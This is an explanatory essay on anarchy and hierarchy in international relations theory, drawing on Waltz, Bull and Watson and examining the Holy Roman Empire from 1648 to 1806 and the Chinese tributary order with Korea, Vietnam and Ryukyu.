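# Anarchy and Hierarchy in the History of International Society

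## What anarchy and hierarchy mean, and what is in dispute

International relations is the academic study of how states deal with one another, and most of its theories start from the observation that no government rules over states. A citizen whose house is burgled can go to the police and the courts, but an invaded state has only its own army and whatever allies it can find. Scholars call this absence of a higher authority anarchy, from a Greek word for lacking a ruler. In this sense, anarchy does not imply disorder, and a peaceful century without a world government is as anarchic as a violent one.

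Hierarchy is an arrangement of actors in ranks. Everyone agrees that it exists inside states, for example between a ministry and a town council. The dispute is about relations between polities. Present-day law gives Tuvalu and China the same standing under the doctrine of sovereign equality. Many earlier rulers did not think of polities as equals. Korean kings sent tribute to the Chinese emperor, the princes of Moldavia and Wallachia (lands now mostly in Romania and Moldova) held office under the Ottoman sultan, and several hundred Indian princes governed their own subjects while Britain ran their foreign affairs. Lawyers called an overlord a suzerain if his vassals kept their own governments but owed him tribute, allegiance or obedience in foreign affairs. They called a state a protectorate if it had given up control of its foreign relations, and often more, to a protecting power by treaty.

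Historians have long known about these arrangements. They and the theorists dispute how much the arrangements matter, and whether they were marginal exceptions in a world of independent states or such a world is itself unusual.

### Waltz and Bull on anarchy

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the anarchy thesis its sharpest form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He wanted to explain why very different states, in very different periods, behave alike, and he looked for the answer in the system rather than in the states. He distinguished two principles by which a system can arrange its parts. He called domestic systems "centralized and hierarchic" because some parts have the right to command and others the duty to obey, as when a court issues an order and a citizen must comply. He called international systems "decentralized and anarchic" because states are formally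 equal, so none has a right to command the others or a duty to obey them.

Waltz drew several consequences from this, which Zarakol summarises in *Theorising Hierarchies*, the introduction to a volume of essays on ranked orders. Where nobody assigns tasks, states do not specialise as a police force and a hospital do. Each raises its own army, collects its own taxes and runs its own courts. They are "like units", which differ in how much power they have but hardly at all in what they do. They act side by side rather than as parts of one body, and each tries to keep some independence, or even to supply all its own needs, because it cannot count on anyone to enforce a promise made to it. History matters to the theory because it includes political units that do not fit this description, such as a vassal that keeps its own courts and taxes while its overlord conducts its wars.

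Anarchy, as Waltz defines it, does not require states to be equally strong, and differences in power explain much in his theory. He accepted that real societies mix anarchy and hierarchy, but he treated them as two distinct types because he thought a theory with two types would explain more than one with a sliding scale.

Writers before Waltz also called international politics anarchic, but they relied on the premise less than he did. The political scientist Jack Donnelly, whose figures Zarakol quotes, counted how often "anarchy" or "anarchic" appears in books on the subject. Three-fifths of those published before 1979 use the words three times or fewer, while four-fifths of the later ones use them ten times or more.

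Hedley Bull had reached a different view of anarchy some years earlier. He belonged to the English School, a loose group of scholars interested in the rules that states share. According to Suganami's *The English School in a Nutshell* (2010), Bull opened a 1966 essay by quoting the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s three meanings of anarchy: absence of rule, disorder, and confusion. He adopted the first and asked whether the other two follow from it among states.

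Bull thought that social order among individuals usually requires a state. But states are more self-sufficient than people and far harder to destroy, so they can survive reasonably well without a protector. Western states had also developed common rules and institutions over the centuries, and these kept a tolerable degree of order among them. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Bull named five such institutions: international law, diplomacy, war, the great powers, and the balance of power, meaning a distribution of strength that keeps any one state from dominating the rest. He used the term "international society" for a group of states that regard themselves as bound by common rules and work such institutions together.

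Critics of the anarchy thesis sometimes miss that, on Bull's view, evidence that states follow rules does not disprove anarchy in the sense that he and Waltz gave the word. The publisher's description of Watson's *The Evolution of International Society* (1992), discussed below, says that the book "demonstrates that relations between states are not normally anarchic". The reason it gives is that elaborate rules regulate those relations. Bull could have accepted that such rules exist and still rejected the conclusion. Evidence against anarchy in this sense has to show that somebody has a right to command. One item on Bull's own list of institutions, the great powers, does point in that direction. If they are an institution of international society, then a society of formal equals has given some of its members a special place.

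His colleagues Charles Manning and Alan James worked on a related puzzle, how international law can bind a state that is supposed to be sovereign. Suganami reports their answer, that "sovereignty" has two meanings when people apply it to states. In the first, it measures legal freedom, and a state has less of it with every treaty it signs. In the second, it is a status that a state holds as long as it is constitutionally independent, meaning that it has not become part of another state. France can therefore take on thousands of obligations and remain exactly as sovereign in the second sense as before. The distinction is harder to apply to a protectorate that has permanently handed over its foreign relations but has never become a province of the protector. Such a state has lost most of its sovereignty in the first sense, and the second definition gives little help in deciding whether it is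 still sovereign in that sense.

### Suzerain systems and Watson's spectrum

Martin Wight called orders of this kind suzerain state-systems, in which one member claims supremacy over the others, and distinguished them from systems of sovereign states. Imperial China and its tributaries are the standard example. *The International Thought of Martin Wight* (Hall, 2006) ranks him among the most influential scholars of international relations in the twentieth century. He sat with Bull on the British Committee on the Theory of International Politics, and Bull introduced his essay collection *Systems of States* (1977).

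A suzerain is easily confused with a merely dominant state. In a system of equals, the strongest state holds a lead that others may contest or overtake. In a suzerain system, the top position is more like an office. It comes with a title, and the lesser members treat it as part of the proper order and may continue to do so even when its holder is weak. Waltz's theory has no room for such an office because it sets the top state apart only by its strength.

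Adam Watson, a British diplomat turned scholar and another member of the committee, wrote that he had "become increasingly doubtful about sharp distinctions" between independent states, suzerain systems and empires. He instead proposed a spectrum from absolute independence to absolute empire, which he divided for convenience into four bands.

Independent states make the final decisions about their domestic and external affairs, although alliances and pressure from neighbours limit their choices. Under hegemony, one power or a small group can set the rules for relations between the members but leaves their internal affairs alone. Watson's examples are the joint leadership of Athens and Sparta after the Persian wars and the five great powers of Europe after 1815. Under dominion, an imperial authority also determines part of the subordinate communities' internal government, but they remain separate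 states. His examples are Herod's kingdom under Augustus, the Indian princes under the British, and eastern Europe under the Soviet Union, an arrangement that had only just ended when he wrote. Empire means direct administration from a centre.

Watson gives suzerainty no band of its own, but discusses it between hegemony and dominion as a vaguer concept. In international law the word usually means that one state controls another politically. In many historical settings, he says, it meant a shadowy overlordship that had very little effect. Knowing that a country was under suzerainty therefore gives some idea of its rank but almost none of who ran it.

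Watson's main historical claim is that the two ends of the spectrum are theoretical absolutes that do not occur in practice. Involvement with others always limits the freedom of independent states, and it limits that of imperial governments too. Positions on the spectrum also shift with time and distance. He asks how often an empire had a core of direct rule, surrounded by a layer of dominion, then one of hegemony, and finally states beyond its influence. Sumer is the oldest system whose workings historians can make out from written records. Watson reads it as a society of independent city states with hegemonial institutions, about halfway along the spectrum.

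Watson also offered a mechanism. Rulers want order, which brings peace and prosperity, but they also want independence, which order limits. Systems may therefore behave like a pendulum, which momentum can carry towards either extreme and gravity pulls back to a middle region somewhere between hegemony and dominion. Commentators closely associate Watson with this image, but *Beyond the pendulum*, a recent article on his thought, notes that he mostly wrote of a spectrum. In his opening chapter, he asks whether the ancient systems show such a pull or vary too much for anyone to generalise.

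Watson's spectrum damages Waltz's thesis less than it may at first appear to. If no real system can reach either end point, then every real system lies between them by definition, and finding one there is no discovery. Waltz's anarchy also differs from Watson's absolute independence. Athens under a Spartan hegemony had to reckon with a stronger neighbour but still had no ruler in law. The cases that count against the anarchy thesis lie further along the spectrum, in the region of dominion, or are hegemonies in which the weaker states accepted the stronger state's right to lay down the law.

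### Legitimate authority and organised inequality

The word hierarchy is also ambiguous, and Janice Bially Mattern and Ayşe Zarakol found scholars using it in two senses in their 2016 review article, *Hierarchies in World Politics*. The narrow sense covers only relationships of legitimate authority, while the broad sense covers any organised inequality between actors, whether or not anyone gives orders.

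Watson defines legitimacy as the acceptance of a ruler's right to be obeyed, as distinct from the ruler's power to coerce, and adds that the attitudes of those who obey determine it. Writers who use the narrow sense mostly picture a bargain in which the weaker party gives up some freedom in return for an order it values. David Kang, for example, argues that between 1368 and 1841 the lesser states of East Asia accepted China's authority because China upheld a Confucian social order that they valued too. David Lake has built a general theory of such contracts, with the United States and its dependants as his leading case.

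To illustrate the broad sense of hierarchy, Zarakol cites David Campbell's *Writing Security*, a study of American foreign policy. Campbell argues that official talk of foreign dangers helped produce the nation's idea of itself, by marking who stood inside and who stood outside, and that it produced the dangers against which the nation then needed protection, rather than only describing them. The hierarchy here lies in language that ranks a superior inside above an inferior outside. It involves no command over a foreign government and no agreement between parties. Other work of this kind deals with rankings by race, class or gender.

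The two groups' views have different implications for whether a hierarchy can be renegotiated. If a hierarchy is a bargain, the parties can renegotiate it, and the superior has a reason to restrain itself because its authority depends on keeping the others content. If a hierarchy is a deep structure, it has already shaped what the parties want and what they can imagine doing, so renegotiation will not change it. Bially Mattern and Zarakol also describe something between the two, in which an actor's place in a ranking gives it a role that guides its conduct.

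Neither sense fits the historical cases exactly. The narrow one excludes a prince who obeys only because a foreign garrison sits outside his capital. The broad one includes him, but also every difference in wealth and prestige between countries. Zarakol herself writes that hierarchy is not particularly difficult to find in most social systems, and that finding it does not take research very far. An intermediate term, governance hierarchy, is more useful for comparing empires, vassals and protectorates. In a governance hierarchy, one polity has a right to command another, either because the other recognises that right or because it is effective in practice. The definition covers the garrisoned prince, but unequal incomes alone do not create such a hierarchy.

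### Three claims that need different evidence

Critics of the anarchy thesis often conflate three claims. The first is that layered orders existed. One well-documented case would establish this, and there are many. Hardly anyone denies it, and Waltz did not.

The second is that such orders were the normal condition of mankind, and sovereign equality a late and local exception. This is a claim about frequency, so testing it requires a count. Decisions about what qualifies as a polity, and whether to count polities, people or years, can settle the result in advance. A great empire with forty small tributaries could count as one case, as forty, or as most of the population of a continent. Watson did not attempt a census but chose the more important and better-documented ancient systems, and tried to cover a representative range. That is sensible for a comparative history, but it is weak evidence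 of what was usual. Zarakol reports that research on hierarchy converges on the view that it is ubiquitous in international politics, which is much easier to show if hierarchy means any organised inequality than if it means rights of command.

The third claim is that hierarchy explains the behaviour of polities better than anarchy does. This would not follow even if every polity before 1800 had a formal overlord, because the strong might still have done as they liked and the weak given way, much as Waltz would expect. Supporting the claim requires evidence of conduct that differs from what one would predict from power alone. Lake and others point to subordinate states that leave much of their defence to the superior, where Waltz's states would look after themselves, and to superiors who hold back when they could take more. But a weak state may also rely on a strong one out of prudence, and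 the strong one may hold back because conquest is expensive.

The most telling evidence comes from times when rank and power did not match. Watson notes that members of some systems agreed there ought to be a suzerain even while no one was effectively exercising the office. If lesser rulers kept seeking confirmation from an overlord who could no longer punish them, fear does not explain it, though habit or advantage at home might. If they dropped him as soon as his armies failed, his title probably never did much to secure their obedience.

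The scholarly debate continues. *After Anarchy?* (2025), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, lists three concepts that scholars now propose as a new foundation for the subject: hierarchy, heterarchy and multiplicity. Heterarchy is Philip Cerny's name for a world of partial hierarchies that overlap and compete across borders and economic sectors. Multiplicity is Justin Rosenberg's term for the fact that many societies coexist. The post leaves open whether any of the three is a firmer foundation than anarchy, and whether the discipline needs a shared foundation at all.

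### Six questions to ask of any ranked order

Titles such as emperor, vassal and protector are poor guides to who decided what, so it helps to ask the same concrete questions about every order, whether the superior was in Vienna, Beijing, Istanbul, London or Washington.

Subordinates could have partial authority to decide on war. Some could fight outsiders but not each other, and others could raise troops only for the superior's campaigns.

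Treaties with outsiders show which rulers could make them and how outsiders saw the order. When a ruler signed treaties in his own name, his foreign partners accepted his authority to do so. A superior that controlled only war and treaties exercised roughly what Watson calls hegemony.

A superior might choose who succeeded to a subordinate throne and remove him if he disappointed, or it might only send a seal and a robe to whichever son had already taken power. The ceremony could look much the same in both cases. A superior that chose the ruler had less need to command anything else, because the ruler knew whom he had to please.

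Who controlled courts and taxes? The order reached ordinary people through these, if at all. The evidence is whether subjects could appeal past their own ruler to his superior, and whether the ruler sent up a fixed tribute or the superior's officials collected the money themselves. The answers to these first four questions are often different authorities for the same territory. This is divided sovereignty, which some writers call graded or layered, and Waltz's picture of like units leaves it out.

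The superior most often promised to protect its subordinates from attack. It might also promise to settle quarrels among them, respect their laws and religion, or simply leave them alone. A duty that both sides acknowledged differs from a kindness that the superior found convenient, but the difference tends to show only when the duty becomes hard to fulfil.

If a superior broke its word, the subordinate might have been able to go to a court, win the support of fellow subordinates, call in a rival power, or rebel with some hope of success. Where a court could rule against the superior and enforce its ruling, there was an authority above both of them, and the two were not in anarchy. Where the subordinate had only allies and arms, the relationship was hierarchical, but there was still no judge between them.

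## The Holy Roman Empire from 1648 to 1806

The Holy Roman Empire was a union of several hundred territories in central Europe, covering present-day Germany and Austria, the Czech lands and parts of their neighbours. Its head was an elected emperor, almost always from the Habsburg dynasty, which also ruled Austria. Its members, the imperial estates, ranged from the electors who chose him, through dukes and prince-bishops, to abbots and small self-governing cities. The Peace of Westphalia, the treaties that ended the Thirty Years War in 1648, renewed this ranked order, which lasted until 1806, although textbooks often present the treaties as the founding act of a Europe of equal and independent states.

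### What the estates received and what stayed above them

Article VIII of the Treaty of Osnabrück, which the emperor signed with Sweden, confirmed the estates' rule over their own territories and allowed each of them to make alliances with other estates or with foreigners for its own security. No alliance could be "against the emperor, the Empire, the public peace, or this treaty", and each estate's oath to the emperor still held. German History in Documents and Images, an online source collection that prints the treaty, describes the right to make alliances as new. Peter Stirk argues in *The Westphalian model and sovereign equality* (2012) that the treaty reaffirmed a right the estates already had.

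The Peace of Westphalia left common business to the Diet, the assembly of the estates, which sat permanently at Regensburg from 1663. The Empire could not declare war, make peace, levy taxes or raise troops without the estates' consent. When the Catholic and Protestant estates divided into two parties, they had to reach an amicable agreement instead of deciding by majority vote. The peace also limited what the princes could do at home. Church lands went to whoever had held them on 1 January 1624, and subjects whose religion differed from their ruler's could worship privately in their own houses.

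Sweden's reward shows how the Empire's layers of authority fitted together. Queen Christina obtained western Pomerania, Bremen and Verden as fiefs of the Empire. She answered to nobody as queen of Sweden, but as holder of these lands she owed the emperor loyalty and had a seat in the Diet.

Two supreme courts stood above the estates, the Imperial Chamber Court and the Aulic Council in Vienna. The estates had secured a good deal of independence for the Chamber Court but never for the Council, as the legal historian Wolfgang Sellert explains, because the emperor alone chose and paid the Council's judges. Many thousands of parties nevertheless took their cases to the Council over some 250 years, partly because they expected it to be faster. The historian Leopold Auer, quoted in Wikipedia's article *Aulic Council*, notes that the Council sometimes reached conclusions different from the emperor's.

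The Empire had no police force to carry out judgments. The Eternal Peace of 1495 had outlawed private war, and the Osnabrück treaty repeated that no estate might pursue its rights by arms. According to Stephen Lazer's review of Patrick Milton's *Intervention and State Sovereignty in Central Europe, 1500–1780* (2022), the Aulic Council first tried to mediate. If that failed, neighbouring princes, usually the directors of the local Circle (a regional group of estates), intervened in the emperor's name. Contemporaries called this an execution. Christopher Close, reviewing the same book, adds that most executions took place in small territories and more often involved a commission of officials than an army.

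### The execution against Mecklenburg

Mecklenburg-Schwerin, a duchy on the Baltic, was one of the larger territories to undergo an execution. Karl Leopold became duke in 1713 and soon quarrelled with his nobles because he wanted to levy taxes for a standing army without their consent. They sued him before the Aulic Council. He looked for a protector abroad, and in 1716 he married a niece of Tsar Peter the Great, whose troops were then in the duchy.

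In 1717 Emperor Charles VI commissioned the rulers of Hanover and Brunswick-Wolfenbüttel to protect the nobles. The Elector of Hanover, who was also King George I of Great Britain, did not want Russia established on his border. But the troops did not march until early 1719, after the emperor had ended a war with the Turks and allied himself with Hanover and Saxony. The duke's men won a skirmish at Walsmühlen that March, but he could not hold the country and soon left it.

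The occupiers then set up a government. Archivportal-D, the joint catalogue of the German archives, lists the papers of a sub-delegation that sat in Rostock from 1719 to 1733 and ran both the imperial execution and the duke's own estates. One file, *Rechtsstreit zwischen Christian Ludwig II. und Herzog Karl Leopold von Mecklenburg-Schwerin*, concerns a lawsuit of the 1720s over the inheritance left by the duke's mother. His younger brother Christian Ludwig complained to the Aulic Council, among other things, that the duke had violated his hunting rights. Karl Leopold was still duke, and still a party before the court whose orders had taken his country from him. In 1723 Charles VI bypassed him and issued orders to all the ducal officials.

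The duke still refused to submit. In 1728 the emperor suspended him and entrusted the government to Christian Ludwig. Michael Ignaz Schmidt's *Neuere Geschichte der Deutschen* (1810 edition) calls this a provisional deposition and records that princes inside and outside the Empire resented it, although they later changed their minds. Many of them had disliked Karl Leopold, but the emperor could have used the same power against them. The emperor later gave Christian Ludwig a new commission. Files in Archivportal-D show that Christian Ludwig paid troops from Schwarzburg, a small principality, and restored the duchy's own court. He became duke in his own right when Karl Leopold died in 1747.

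It therefore took eleven years to suspend the duke and another nineteen before the duchy had an undisputed ruler. Lazer notes that the Habsburgs negotiated throughout with Hanover, Prussia and others, so the emperor's command depended heavily on neighbouring rulers' willingness to carry it out. Hanover and Prussia held several Mecklenburg districts for decades as security for their costs, but Hanover returned its districts in 1768 and Prussia in 1787, and the duchy survived. Rivalry may partly explain why these two stronger neighbours, with troops in a helpless country, did not divide it, since neither would have let the other take the larger share. But the emperor's commission also gave them a limited task and left the title to the duchy with its own dynasty.

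### Silesia and the limits of enforcement

In December 1740, seven months after he became king of Prussia, Frederick II invaded Silesia, a rich Habsburg province. The Empire took no military action to enforce its law against him. Emperor Charles VI had died in October, and the imperial throne stood empty until 1742, when the electors chose Charles Albert of Bavaria, who was fighting the Habsburgs on Frederick's side. Charles VI's daughter Maria Theresa had to fight for Silesia with her own armies, and in 1742 she gave up most of it.

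Saxony is a fairer test of the imperial courts than Silesia, which belonged to the crown of Bohemia, where the courts had hardly any jurisdiction. Frederick invaded Saxony in 1756, and in January 1757 the Diet voted for an execution against him. He routed the Empire's army and its French allies at Rossbach in November. The same procedure had worked against Karl Leopold, when Hanover enforced it, but Frederick had inherited some 80,000 soldiers, and no combination of neighbours could enforce it against him.

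Frederick II of Prussia thought little of the Empire. He compared a prince's envoy at the Diet to a dog barking at the moon, and he left imperial affairs to his officials while handling relations with the great powers himself. Most historians have concluded that he had no use for the Empire until late in his reign, when he organised a League of Princes against the Habsburg emperor Joseph II. Wilson (2008), in *Prussia's Relations with the Holy Roman Empire, 1740-1786*, argues that he saw its value much earlier. Its constitution helped him neutralise threats to his more exposed provinces and hold back the Habsburgs, so he wanted its rules kept in force even though they could not restrain him when he was determined to break them.

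### Who decided what

The larger estates kept armies and could fight in foreign wars, but not against each other. They signed treaties in their own names within the limits of Article VIII. Measured by control of war and treaties alone, the emperor's power over a prince such as the king of Prussia fell short of hegemony on Watson's spectrum. He had something close to dominion over an indebted free city, since he could send commissioners to take charge of its finances.

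Secular princes inherited their lands and received a formal investiture from the emperor, while cathedral chapters elected the prince-bishops. The emperor could seldom choose a ruler himself, and in Mecklenburg, an exception, he needed a long lawsuit to do so. Unlike most suzerains, he owed his own office to his vassals. The electors chose him, and they made each candidate sign an electoral capitulation, a list of promises about how he would govern.

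Territorial rulers ran their own courts and collected their own taxes, from which they paid contributions to the Empire. Subjects could often appeal beyond their ruler to the imperial courts, as the Mecklenburg nobles did. The strongest princes obtained exemptions from such appeals, and Prussia was fully exempt by about 1750. The Empire therefore had less authority within larger territories.

The emperor's main duty was to uphold the estates' rights and the peace. If a fellow prince infringed those rights, an estate could go to court. If the emperor did, the estate could turn to the Chamber Court, the Diet, or France and Sweden, which had guaranteed the settlement. It could also wait for the next imperial election, when the electors could set new conditions in the capitulation the emperor had to accept. In 1741 ministers of the old princely houses, meeting at Offenbach, asked the electors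 to bar the next emperor from removing a ruler without the Diet, even provisionally. The electors put the rule into the capitulation, and the imperial lawyer Johann Jakob Moser connected it with the Mecklenburg case and a similar one in Nassau-Siegen. The estates had limited the emperor's power without a war. Relations among them were not anarchic in Waltz's sense, because a common authority had the right to judge between them. That right still applied between Austria and Prussia, but nobody could enforce it.

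### How the small members survived, and how they disappeared

For a century and a half, abbeys with a few villages and cities with almost no army existed beside states that could easily have conquered them. Their legal status was their first protection. They were "immediate", meaning that they stood directly under the Empire, with no prince in between, and an attack on one was a breach of the public peace. Wilson writes that the weaker members could not survive without the Empire and co-operated with the emperor as long as he did not threaten its tranquillity. Habsburg emperors could depend on their support in the Diet, where the great princes often opposed the emperor. Imperial commissions also rescued small territories from bankruptcy and violent rulers, which removed one excuse for neighbours to intervene.

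The balance of power worked in the same direction as imperial law, because Austria and Prussia each opposed the other's gains. It is hard to say how much each contributed, since their effects mostly coincided until the 1790s. Territory still changed hands within the Empire. Frederick the Great observed that princely families died out and their land passed to the survivors, and he acquired East Frisia in 1744 as the heir to its extinct dynasty.

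French armies then overran the lands west of the Rhine, and in the Treaty of Lunéville (1801) the emperor accepted their loss. The treaty promised the dispossessed princes compensation from inside the Empire, which meant taking land from its weaker members. France and Russia drew up a plan, and a committee of the Diet gave it legal form in February 1803. The Empire's own institutions thereby abolished nearly all the church states and all but six of the free cities. The Habsburgs, though guardians of the imperial order, also took part and received the bishoprics of Trent and Brixen.

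Historians call this mediatisation, because a territory that had been immediate, or subject directly to the emperor, passed under another prince. Mediatisation went further in July 1806, when sixteen princes formed the Confederation of the Rhine under Napoleon's protection and shared out the lands of lesser neighbours. Francis II abdicated on 6 August and declared the Empire dissolved. Fewer than forty of some three hundred estates were still states in 1815.

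After 1806, a German state's survival depended on favour. Napoleon included the prince of Liechtenstein in his confederation, and the country still exists. *Grand Duke Carl*, a biographical page on the ruler of Mecklenburg-Strelitz, reports that French troops occupied his duchy although he had declared himself neutral. According to the page, he avoided the exile his cousin in Schwerin suffered because he was the brother of the British queen and the father of the Prussian queen.

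The larger princes had wanted to annex smaller territories long before 1803. By then, however, the strongest power in Europe backed annexation, and neither the emperor nor Prussia would defend the old rules against it. The order had protected its smallest members as long as its strongest members found it useful or feared one another.

### The dispute over 1648

Andreas Osiander made the best-known attack on the textbook account in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001). He argues that scholars judge present trends against a largely imaginary past, created by a later preoccupation with sovereignty. The treaties contain no declaration that states are sovereign or equal, and their provisions on the estates' powers concern the Empire, not Europe as a whole. The Latin term in the treaties for what the princes held is *ius territoriale*, or territorial jurisdiction.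 According to Stirk, the French offered to insert the word "sovereignty" and the other side declined. The negotiators mostly wanted to restore what had existed before the war.

The Dutch seem to have disputed their place in a ranking while accepting that the ranking existed. When French diplomats asked whether they claimed equality with the king of France, the Dutch said no. They wanted the same treatment as Venice and did not want to be put on a level with a vassal of the Empire.

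Stirk found that eighteenth-century writers who argued for sovereign equality did not appeal to 1648, and that the link between the two became common only towards the end of the nineteenth century. The lawyer Leo Gross then made it nearly unquestioned with an article for the treaties' three-hundredth anniversary, in which he called the peace "the majestic portal which leads from the old into the new world". Sebastian Schmidt (2011), in *To Order the Minds of Scholars*, found that the phrase "Westphalian system" took on its present meaning, a package of state sovereignty, territoriality and non-intervention, only from the late 1960s. A doctrine of equal legal standing developed after 1648, from sources other than the peace.

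A good defence of 1648 as a turning point has to drop the claim about equality and rest on other changes. The Osnabrück treaty declared void any objection based on canon law or on agreements with the popes, which denied the papacy a veto over a European settlement. It also recognised the Swiss cantons as exempt from the Empire's courts. The research centre Forschungsstelle "Westfälischer Friede" calls the peace a "double peace", both a treaty between powers and a constitutional settlement inside the Empire. The outside kings who guaranteed it thus acquired a lasting legal interest in how German princes governed. Osiander thinks that this guarantee never mattered in practice. Milton thinks that it did, and that it wrote intervention in another state's internal affairs into treaty law for the first time. If he is right, 1648 was a turning point towards legally sanctioned intervention, which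 is close to the opposite of what the textbooks teach.

Daniel Philpott defends the older view by citing the alliance clause, which he reads as recognising a crucial prerogative of sovereign states. Stirk replies that in 1648 the capacity to make treaties did not imply sovereignty, since the great trading companies could also make treaties and wage war. The later history of the estates also counts against Philpott's reading. The clause gave the elector of Brandenburg and the smallest abbot in the Diet the same right, but a century later, of the two, only the elector was acting as an independent power. By then Brandenburg's rulers had acquired a crown in Prussia, outside the Empire, and one of the largest armies in Europe.

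## The Chinese tributary order from 1368 to 1841

The order centred on China ran on ceremony and correspondence, without the courts, assembly and written limits on the emperor that the Holy Roman Empire had in the same centuries. The Ming dynasty (1368–1644) and the Qing (1644–1912), whose founders were Manchus from beyond the north-eastern frontier, held that the emperor was the Son of Heaven, with no equal on earth. Rulers in Korea, Vietnam, the Ryukyu Islands and elsewhere acknowledged this, at least in writing, and sent him tribute. Scholars who think that states of unequal rank can live in peace cite this order more than any other, and usually date it from the founding of the Ming to 1841, during the Opium War with Britain.

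### Investiture, tribute and the calendar

Investiture was the emperor's recognition of a foreign ruler. A new king sent envoys to ask for it, and the emperor answered with a patent, a seal and the title of king, which ranked below his own. The king declared himself the emperor's subject and received proof that he was the lawful ruler, which could help him against rivals at home. He also adopted the Chinese calendar, so his letters to Beijing were dated by the year of the emperor's reign.

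Tribute was mostly local goods, and the emperor gave presents in return. Kang, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *War, Rebellion, and Intervention under Hierarchy*, count 74 Vietnamese missions under the Ming and 42 between 1644 and 1839, or roughly one every four years. A mission could include hundreds of officials, interpreters, physicians and messengers, and typically spent six months in Beijing. Higher-ranked countries could send missions more often and trade on better terms. Vietnam sent fewer missions during political conflict. It sent only one in the reign of the Yongle emperor (1403–24), who occupied the country, and only four in the 45 years of the Jiajing reign, when two Vietnamese dynasties were competing for the throne.

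Much of the contact was more routine. *The Chinese Tributary System and Traditional International Order in East Asia* (Chen, 2020) describes the letters that the Korean king exchanged with the Chinese Ministry of Rites about almanacs, trade, shipwrecks and border crime. The letters took the form used between government offices of equal rank, so on paper the king and the ministry were equals. When Koreans killed someone on the Chinese side of the border, judges from both countries tried them together, or Korea tried them at home. In 1701 the Korean court complained of Chinese boats fishing off its coast, and the ministry told it to record the crews' names and home districts so that officials there could punish them. In 1831 villagers in Zhejiang looted a Korean merchant ship that had drifted ashore. The county magistrate arrested five of them, and the emperor ordered the county to pay the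 merchants for whatever it had not yet recovered.

### Korea, Vietnam and Ryukyu as subordinates

The first Ming emperor left his descendants a list of fifteen countries not to invade, including Korea, Vietnam and Japan. His own relations with Korea were tense, as Hui (2023) describes in *‘Getting Asia right’*. In 1370 King Kongmin agreed to become a tributary, but that year he also sent troops into disputed territory despite a Ming warning. When an envoy came to set up a stone marking Korea's lower rank, the king avoided meeting him and later threw the stone away. In 1388 the Ming demanded northern Korea. Yi Songgye, the general sent to fight them, turned his army round, seized power and founded the Choson dynasty. He pledged submission, and the Ming let him keep the land. A later king, T'aejong, told his officials to serve the Ming with complete integrity and also to strengthen the fortifications.

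Vietnamese rulers called themselves king when they wrote to Beijing and emperor when they addressed their own subjects. Chinese doctrine allowed only one emperor, so the title they used at home contradicted the lower rank they accepted in their letters. They also collected tribute from others, including the Cham kingdom to their south. In 1540 the Ming massed 100,000 men on the border to punish the usurper Mạc Đăng Dung. He crossed it bareheaded and on his knees with forty officials and gave up a small strip of land. He accepted the title of a Ming frontier administrator, a lower rank than earlier rulers had held, while his son reigned in Vietnam as king.

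Ryukyu, a kingdom in the islands around Okinawa, had paid tribute to China since 1372. In 1609 Satsuma, a domain in southern Japan, invaded it with the approval of Tokugawa Ieyasu, the retired shogun who still held real power. Satsuma's army captured King Shō Nei and forced him to submit. He returned to his throne, and his successors went on sending tribute to China, normally every second year, and accepting Chinese investiture. Satsuma wanted this to continue because the tribute missions gave it a share of trade with China, and its officials on the islands kept out of sight when Chinese envoys came to invest a new king. Satsuma collected taxes and supervised the government, while the emperor supplied a title and access to a Chinese port. Both relationships can be called suzerainty, although Satsuma's control was close to what Watson called dominion and China's hardly reached hegemony. The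 arrangement lasted until Japan annexed the kingdom in 1879.

### Kang's argument that accepted rank kept the peace

David Kang, whom the narrow school of hierarchy scholars often cites, has made the fullest case that this order was peaceful because its members believed in it. In *International Relations Theory and East Asian History*, Kang (2013) hypothesizes that two states will have a stable relationship if they agree on their relative status, even when one is much stronger, and will be more prone to conflict if they disagree, whatever the balance of power between them.

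Kang's main evidence is that China fought repeatedly with the mobile pastoral peoples to its north and west but rarely with Korea, Vietnam and Japan, which had borrowed its script, its Confucian learning and much of its statecraft. China was much stronger than both groups, so its strength cannot explain the difference. Kang argues that the "Sinicised" states shared China's idea of legitimate rank and the pastoral peoples did not. Kang, Shaw and Fu (2016), in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841*, attribute the peace directly to a shared hierarchy that rested on a Confucian worldview.

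Kang also cites a negotiation over the Korean border in the early eighteenth century, which the historian Andre Schmid reconstructed. The Qing side never threatened force. When its envoy produced an imperial decree, Korean resistance "vanished", and the resulting border slightly favoured Korea and held until the end of the dynasty. Kang asks why a piece of paper had that effect if only power mattered. A sceptic can answer that the envoy had no need to threaten force, because Qing armies had invaded Korea twice in the previous century. Fear explains the favourable terms less well, because a court that relied on it could have taken more.

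### What the Vietnamese annals can test

Kang and colleagues tried to support the argument with numbers. They coded a chronicle that the Vietnamese court commissioned in 1859 and published in 1884, and added the results to earlier work on Chinese and Korean records. The data set has more than 1,200 entries for the years 1365 to 1789, of which 279 are violent incidents from the Vietnamese chronicle. For each incident they recorded the kind of violence and the parties, such as states, pirates, rebels, rival dynasties or court factions. The chronicle gives no casualty figures, so they could not apply the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths for a war. Instead, they judged from the text whether a clash was a war or a border skirmish.

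They set out seven hypotheses. In a stable hierarchy, both sides should openly recognise their ranks, and the arrangement should outlast a mere imbalance of power. Three more hypotheses come from realism, which explains politics among states by power, and two of these are named after John Mearsheimer and Waltz. Where there is no hierarchy, the strong state should try to conquer the weak one, the weak state should arm and watch its neighbour closely, and weak states should ally with one another. The last two hypotheses also concern hierarchy. The superior should support the subordinate's ruler against enemies at home, and that ruler should welcome the intervention. The subordinate should also copy the superior's institutions.

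About 69 per cent of the Vietnamese incidents were internal, mostly revolts and contests for the throne. Kang and colleagues report interstate war in 27 of about 400 years (7 per cent) in their introduction, but their table lists it in 39 of 424 years (9 per cent). Most of the interstate war entries come from the Ming occupation of 1407 to 1428. Kang and colleagues conclude that Vietnamese rulers worried mainly about rebels and about neighbours to the south and west.

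The finding that internal violence dominated looks sound, but the figures on China need careful interpretation. The Chinese state accounts for 8.4 per cent of the 560 participants listed, and each incident has about two listings. If the coders listed China once per incident, it took part in about one incident in six, more than any other foreign state. Counting incidents also cannot correct for bias in the source. Court scholars compiled it long after most of the events, for an emperor devoted to Confucian learning, and they might have passed over earlier fears of China. Kang and colleagues acknowledge the source's limitations but consider it the best available.

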